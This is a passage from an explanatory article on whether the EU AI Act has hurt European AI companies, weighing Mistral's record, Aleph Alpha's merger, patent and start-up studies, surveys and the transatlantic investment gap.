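Mistral is harsher about regulation in general in its policy paper, warning that the growing complexity of overlapping EU laws "risks stifling investment", along with growth and innovation. It wants the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act, data-protection law and five other digital laws, and to have standards and guidelines ready before new rules apply. For general-purpose models, it asks for clearer documentation requirements, defined systemic-risk thresholds, and access to regulatory sandboxes, where developers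 can test products under a regulator's supervision.

But only two of the paper's 22 proposals are mainly about simplifying digital rules. Most of the others concern visas, research funding, capital markets, public procurement and computing infrastructure. On copyright, Mistral proposes a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider of AI models in Europe to fund cultural work. In return, providers would be safe from lawsuits over training on material from the open web.

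One of Mistral's proposals would add to the AI Act's paperwork. It would require AI providers with more than €500 million in annual revenue to publish independently verified assessments of their environmental impact before they can win public contracts, and to include these assessments in the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. Mistral would itself be above that limit if it met its revenue target, so it probably would not propose this if it found the existing documentation ruinous.

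By October 2026 Mensch was arguing mainly with Europeans who wanted to leave the most advanced models to others. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had argued that Europe could gain more from using such models than from building them. In his essay "Build or surrender", Mensch called leaving advanced models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". He wrote that Europe already pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and that the owner of a closed model can set its price and decide what customers may do with it. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, that Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more capital. In November, Mensch told EU leaders that Europe had the technology and talent it needed but lacked speed, capital and coordination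 between member states, according to 观察者网's *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局* (2026).

Mensch would gain from lighter rules, so it matters that he keeps putting other problems first. This supports the Act's defenders on the limited point that the law has been a smaller obstacle for Mistral than a shortage of capital or a fragmented market. But Mistral also warns that EU rules as a whole could stifle investment, so defenders can't claim that the company is satisfied with EU regulation.

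Critics of the Act can fairly say that Mistral is a poor guide to how other start-ups are doing. Few of them have a president recommending them to large companies, a defence ministry as a customer, or a product that becomes more attractive whenever the US government alarms Europeans.

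## What do studies of the wider European AI sector show?

Even if Mistral were a typical start-up, its record could not show the Act's average effect on European AI companies, because nobody can observe how those companies would have done without the law. People also notice Mistral because it succeeded, and if the Act has put some people off founding companies, nobody can see the companies they would have founded.

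### How funding can rise while a law does harm

Suppose that in the year before a law, founders start 100 AI companies and each company raises €10 million. The next year, another 100 people want to start one, but the law deters ten of them. Of the 90 companies that do start, 89 raise €10 million each and one raises €3 billion, because investors everywhere have become keen on AI.

| | Start-ups | Total funding |
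|---|---|---|
| Year before the law | 100 | €1.00 billion |
| Year after, with the law | 90 | €3.89 billion |
| Year after, if there had been no law | 100 | €3.99 billion |

Funding almost quadruples, yet the law has deprived the country of ten companies and €100 million. Comparing the first two rows doesn't reveal this loss, because the boom is so much larger. Seeing it requires the third row, which contains information nobody has in real life.

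The loss could also have been far bigger. If the law deterred ten founders at random, the founder of the €3 billion company had a one-in-ten chance of being among them. In that case, the country would have raised only €0.9 billion, and nobody could have named the missing company. The average loss across both possibilities is about €400 million, four times the loss in the table. The table shows a smaller loss because it covers only the case in which the big company survived, and anyone who starts from Mistral's success is also considering only that case.

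Actual funding totals are similarly lopsided. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, put very large deals at about 73% of the value of global AI investment. They also found that IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but 28% when they counted only investors from EU member states. A single entry in the data accounted for most of that difference.

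### Products withheld and companies that leave

Funding totals also don't measure harm to users. When an American company keeps a product out of the EU, European businesses lose a tool, but European start-ups don't necessarily raise less money, and a local rival might raise more.

Meta (2026) told the European Commission in March 2026 that it had launched its AI assistant in the EU nearly 18 months late, in March 2025, and then only as a text chatbot without the visual features available elsewhere. It said the assistant also reached its smart glasses in Europe a year late. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) add in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty.

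The delays matter, but it is unclear how much the AI Act contributed to them. Meta was arguing for looser rules in general, and it mostly blamed data-protection and competition law. The assistant also arrived before any of the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

Losing access to an AI product can be expensive for firms. Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in spring 2023. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises research by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, who found that shares of Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. This was a sudden ban on the leading product, so a delayed or reduced feature would presumably cost firms much less.

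There is less evidence on relocation. While the Act was still a draft, the German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European start-ups, according to the French news site ActuIA. The newsletter The AI Man reports that 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving away, which would be about 18 companies. That figure doesn't show how many actually moved.

Some start-ups may also have feared duties that the Act would not impose on them. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* reports that nearly a third of EU AI start-ups in one study thought their AI would count as high-risk, about twice the Commission's highest estimate. A company can still leave because of a mistaken fear, though clearer guidance could correct the mistake without changing the law.

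Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, used patent records to look for a brain drain. In 2022, inventors living in the United States contributed the equivalent of 98 AI patents to EU applicants, while inventors living in the EU contributed 77 to American applicants. They conclude that talent flows towards Europe. But the records show where inventors live, so a researcher who moves from Paris to San Francisco counts as an American inventor. The figures show that European companies employ researchers in the United States, but not whether Europeans are leaving.

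### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was Germany's best-known developer of language models. In November 2023, a month before Mistral's second round, it announced $500 million in funding, though only about €110 million was equity. Its revenue that year was under €1 million. It has since moved from developing frontier models to making software that helps customers integrate AI, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

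On 16 September 2026, about a week after Mistral announced its €3 billion round, Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with the Canadian developer Cohere. The merged company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Regulators still have to approve the deal (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*).

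Citing Aleph Alpha to show that the Act ruins European developers would be as weak an argument as citing Mistral to show that it doesn't stifle innovation. Both companies faced the same law, and Aleph Alpha was already struggling to find customers before the Act came into force.

It is unclear whether the merger is a loss for European AI. The EU will have one fewer independent developer, but Schwarz, the German retail group that owns Lidl, is investing €500 million in the combined company, and Aleph Alpha released a new open-weight model, Kolibri, in October. Whether the €500 million counts as European AI investment depends on which country statisticians assign the combined company to.

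### Patents

Tomić and Dragičević also made the broadest comparison of AI innovation in the EU and elsewhere. They counted applications to the European Patent Office for core AI technologies, such as neural networks, and compared 2021 with the average for 2016 to 2020. Applications grew by 97.9% in the EU, 78.6% in the United States and 102.3% in the rest of the world. Growth was also higher in the EU than in the United States when they counted only patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, a rough test of quality.

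This is good evidence that European AI research was healthy in 2021, but it is little evidence of the Act's effects. Tomić and Dragičević treat the Commission's proposal in April 2021 as the start of the law, and 2021 is their only year of data for the period after it. Companies apply for patents after months or years of research, so most of the 2021 applications must describe work that began before the proposal.

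Their more demanding test uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier record resembles the EU's. For AI patents, the mix was half American, with smaller shares of Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. After the proposal, AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the EU than in the mix. To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the exercise for each of eleven other places as if it had passed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh of the twelve (p = 0.583), so the difference can't be distinguished from chance.

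The EU was also spending heavily on technology at the time, through the €43 billion Chips Act and its research programmes. The study's measure of this spending rose and fell almost exactly in step with the regulation (a correlation above 0.95), so the study couldn't separate their effects. Even a clear rise in patents could have come from the subsidies.

The paper compared 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and found that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between EU and American research spending as a share of GDP. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explain much more. But the paper measured regulation with the OECD's general index of product-market rules, which covers areas such as barriers to entry and state control of companies. That index doesn't measure the burden of the AI Act, and the data end before the Act came into force. The result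 still counts against blaming European regulation in general for the gap.

By contrast, Meta's submission cites a fall in Europe's share of the world's AI patents, from nearly 10% in 2010 to under 3%. Both sets of figures could be right. Tomić and Dragičević count only applications made in Europe, and European applications can grow quickly while Europe's share of the world total shrinks, if China's grow faster. Meta's comparison also starts eleven years before the Commission proposed the Act.

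### New companies

The best evidence for the critics is a 2025 thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, which deals with companies that were never founded. It applies a method called difference-in-differences to data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. As an invented example, suppose that founders start 100 companies a year in both the EU and the United States before a law, then 110 in the EU and 140 in the United States after it. The method assumes that the EU number would also have risen by 40 without the law, so it estimates that the law prevented 30 start-ups a year, even though the EU number rose.

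According to the thesis, the founding of AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after April 2021, and this result held in several further checks. This supports the claim that the Act has left the EU with less AI innovation than it would otherwise have had.

The method only works if the EU would have followed the American trend without the law, which is doubtful for these years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and set off an investment boom centred on American companies, which could explain some of the relative fall. The data also end in 2023, before the final text existed, so the thesis can at most measure the effect of expecting the Act. The thesis also says the discouragement can be temporary.

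There can be fewer start-ups and more patents at the same time if established companies do more research. There is some evidence that investors expected the Act to favour companies already used to EU rules. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, examined share prices around the April 2021 proposal. Shares in firms with a deep EU presence and fast AI hiring did better than others, especially if the firms worked on high-risk AI or had complied with similar rules before. This fits Mensch's view that regulation favours big companies. But the paper compares firms with each other, so it doesn't show whether the sector as a whole gained or lost.

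Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied six years of healthcare data and found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings or venture funding after the EU announced the Act. The exception was data from the OECD, in which average values differed between EU and non-EU countries.

Medical devices may be a poor place to look for early harm, since their makers already needed regulatory approval and the Act's duties for AI inside regulated products don't start until August 2028. A null result can also mean a study was too weak to detect an effect. Bertamini and colleagues show that if a few countries supply most of the useful variation, adding more observations from those countries doesn't help.

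These studies all measure reactions to the proposal. No comparable study of start-ups or patents appears to cover the period since August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began.

### A survey of small technology companies

One survey took place only a few weeks after that date. Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reported for the news site Semafor that nearly 60% of small European developers had experienced product delays because of regulation, compared with 44% of American ones. About a third of the Europeans had removed or downgraded features. The App Association, a trade group that campaigns against this kind of regulation, sponsored the survey.

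Many American developers also report regulatory delays, even without an AI Act. Only the difference of about 15 percentage points between the European and American figures could be due to European rules, and the sponsor blames data-protection and competition law as well as the AI Act. The European sample of 557 companies also included 123 from Britain, where the Act applies only to companies that serve the EU market.

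The full results, in TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), show much less hostility to regulation than the headline. Of the companies surveyed, 61% expected rules to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust. Additional rules would strengthen innovation according to 59%, and only 15% thought they would weaken it. Most were at least somewhat confident that they could comply.

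The App Association estimates that delays cost the average small technology company in the EU or Britain between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of this is savings that companies supposedly missed because AI tools reached them late. The calculation multiplies a typical company's operating costs of $1.75 million by the length of the delay, the share of companies that save money with AI, and some other adjustments. It leaves out how much those companies save, which was a median of 8.9% of costs in the survey. Including that figure would cut the missed savings from $78,000–$313,000 to about $7,000–$28,000.

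The other part of the estimate, $31,000 to $62,000 in lost revenue, is based on an assumed 5% to 10% loss among companies that lost clients. With the savings corrected, the total would be roughly $38,000 to $90,000. That is still a lot for a small company, but it covers all European technology rules and depends on companies' answers to a poll.

### What happened after the data-protection law

There is better evidence on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study of 97,717 venture deals between 2014 and 2019. After the law took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. Deals by EU investors showed no significant decline. The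 American retreat eased over time. (The Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the study's four authors.)

These percentages can't be carried over to the AI Act. The GDPR applied all at once to almost every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act applies in stages and places no duties on most AI systems.

The pattern may still indicate where harm would appear. Falls were larger for new ventures raising money for the first time than for companies raising a further round, perhaps because investors already knew the older companies. If the AI Act works in the same way, Mistral's fifth funding round is one of the least likely places for damage to appear.

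### The investment gap with the United States

Critics of EU regulation often point to how far Europe trails the United States in AI investment. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) gives figures for 2020 to 2025, from which the last row and the ratios follow:

| | United States | Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All venture capital | €1,330 billion | €252 billion | 5.3 |
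| Share that went to AI | 34% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Venture capital for AI | €452 billion | €45 billion | 10 |

The gap has probably grown since. HumanXAI (2026), citing Crunchbase data, puts all European venture funding in 2025 at $58 billion. In February 2026 alone, three American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo) raised $156 billion.

Most of the tenfold difference in AI venture investment, which Meta uses as evidence that EU rules do harm, comes from the larger amount of venture capital invested in the United States overall. If European investors had put 34% of their venture capital into AI, as American investors did, the United States would still have invested more than five times as much in AI.

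The gap is also older than the Act. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER. Tomić and Dragičević found that the gap in research spending widened steadily from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023, and did not widen faster when the EU adopted major regulations.

The Commission's report gives other causes. EU investors provide most of the money for small early rounds, but their participation falls to 26% in AI deals above €25 million. Large European companies supply 25% of the venture capital invested in the EU but only 15% of what goes to AI. Regulation could still make these problems worse, for example by discouraging the large companies, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether it has done so.

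Neither the gap nor Mistral's growth shows whether the Act does harm, because neither shows how European AI companies would have done without it. People also draw opposite conclusions from Europe's weakness. Meta argues for looser rules, pointing out that the United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024 and the EU three. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, notes that the EU depends far more on American digital services than the United States does on European ones, and argues that implementing the AI Act, together with capital-market reform, would reduce that dependence.
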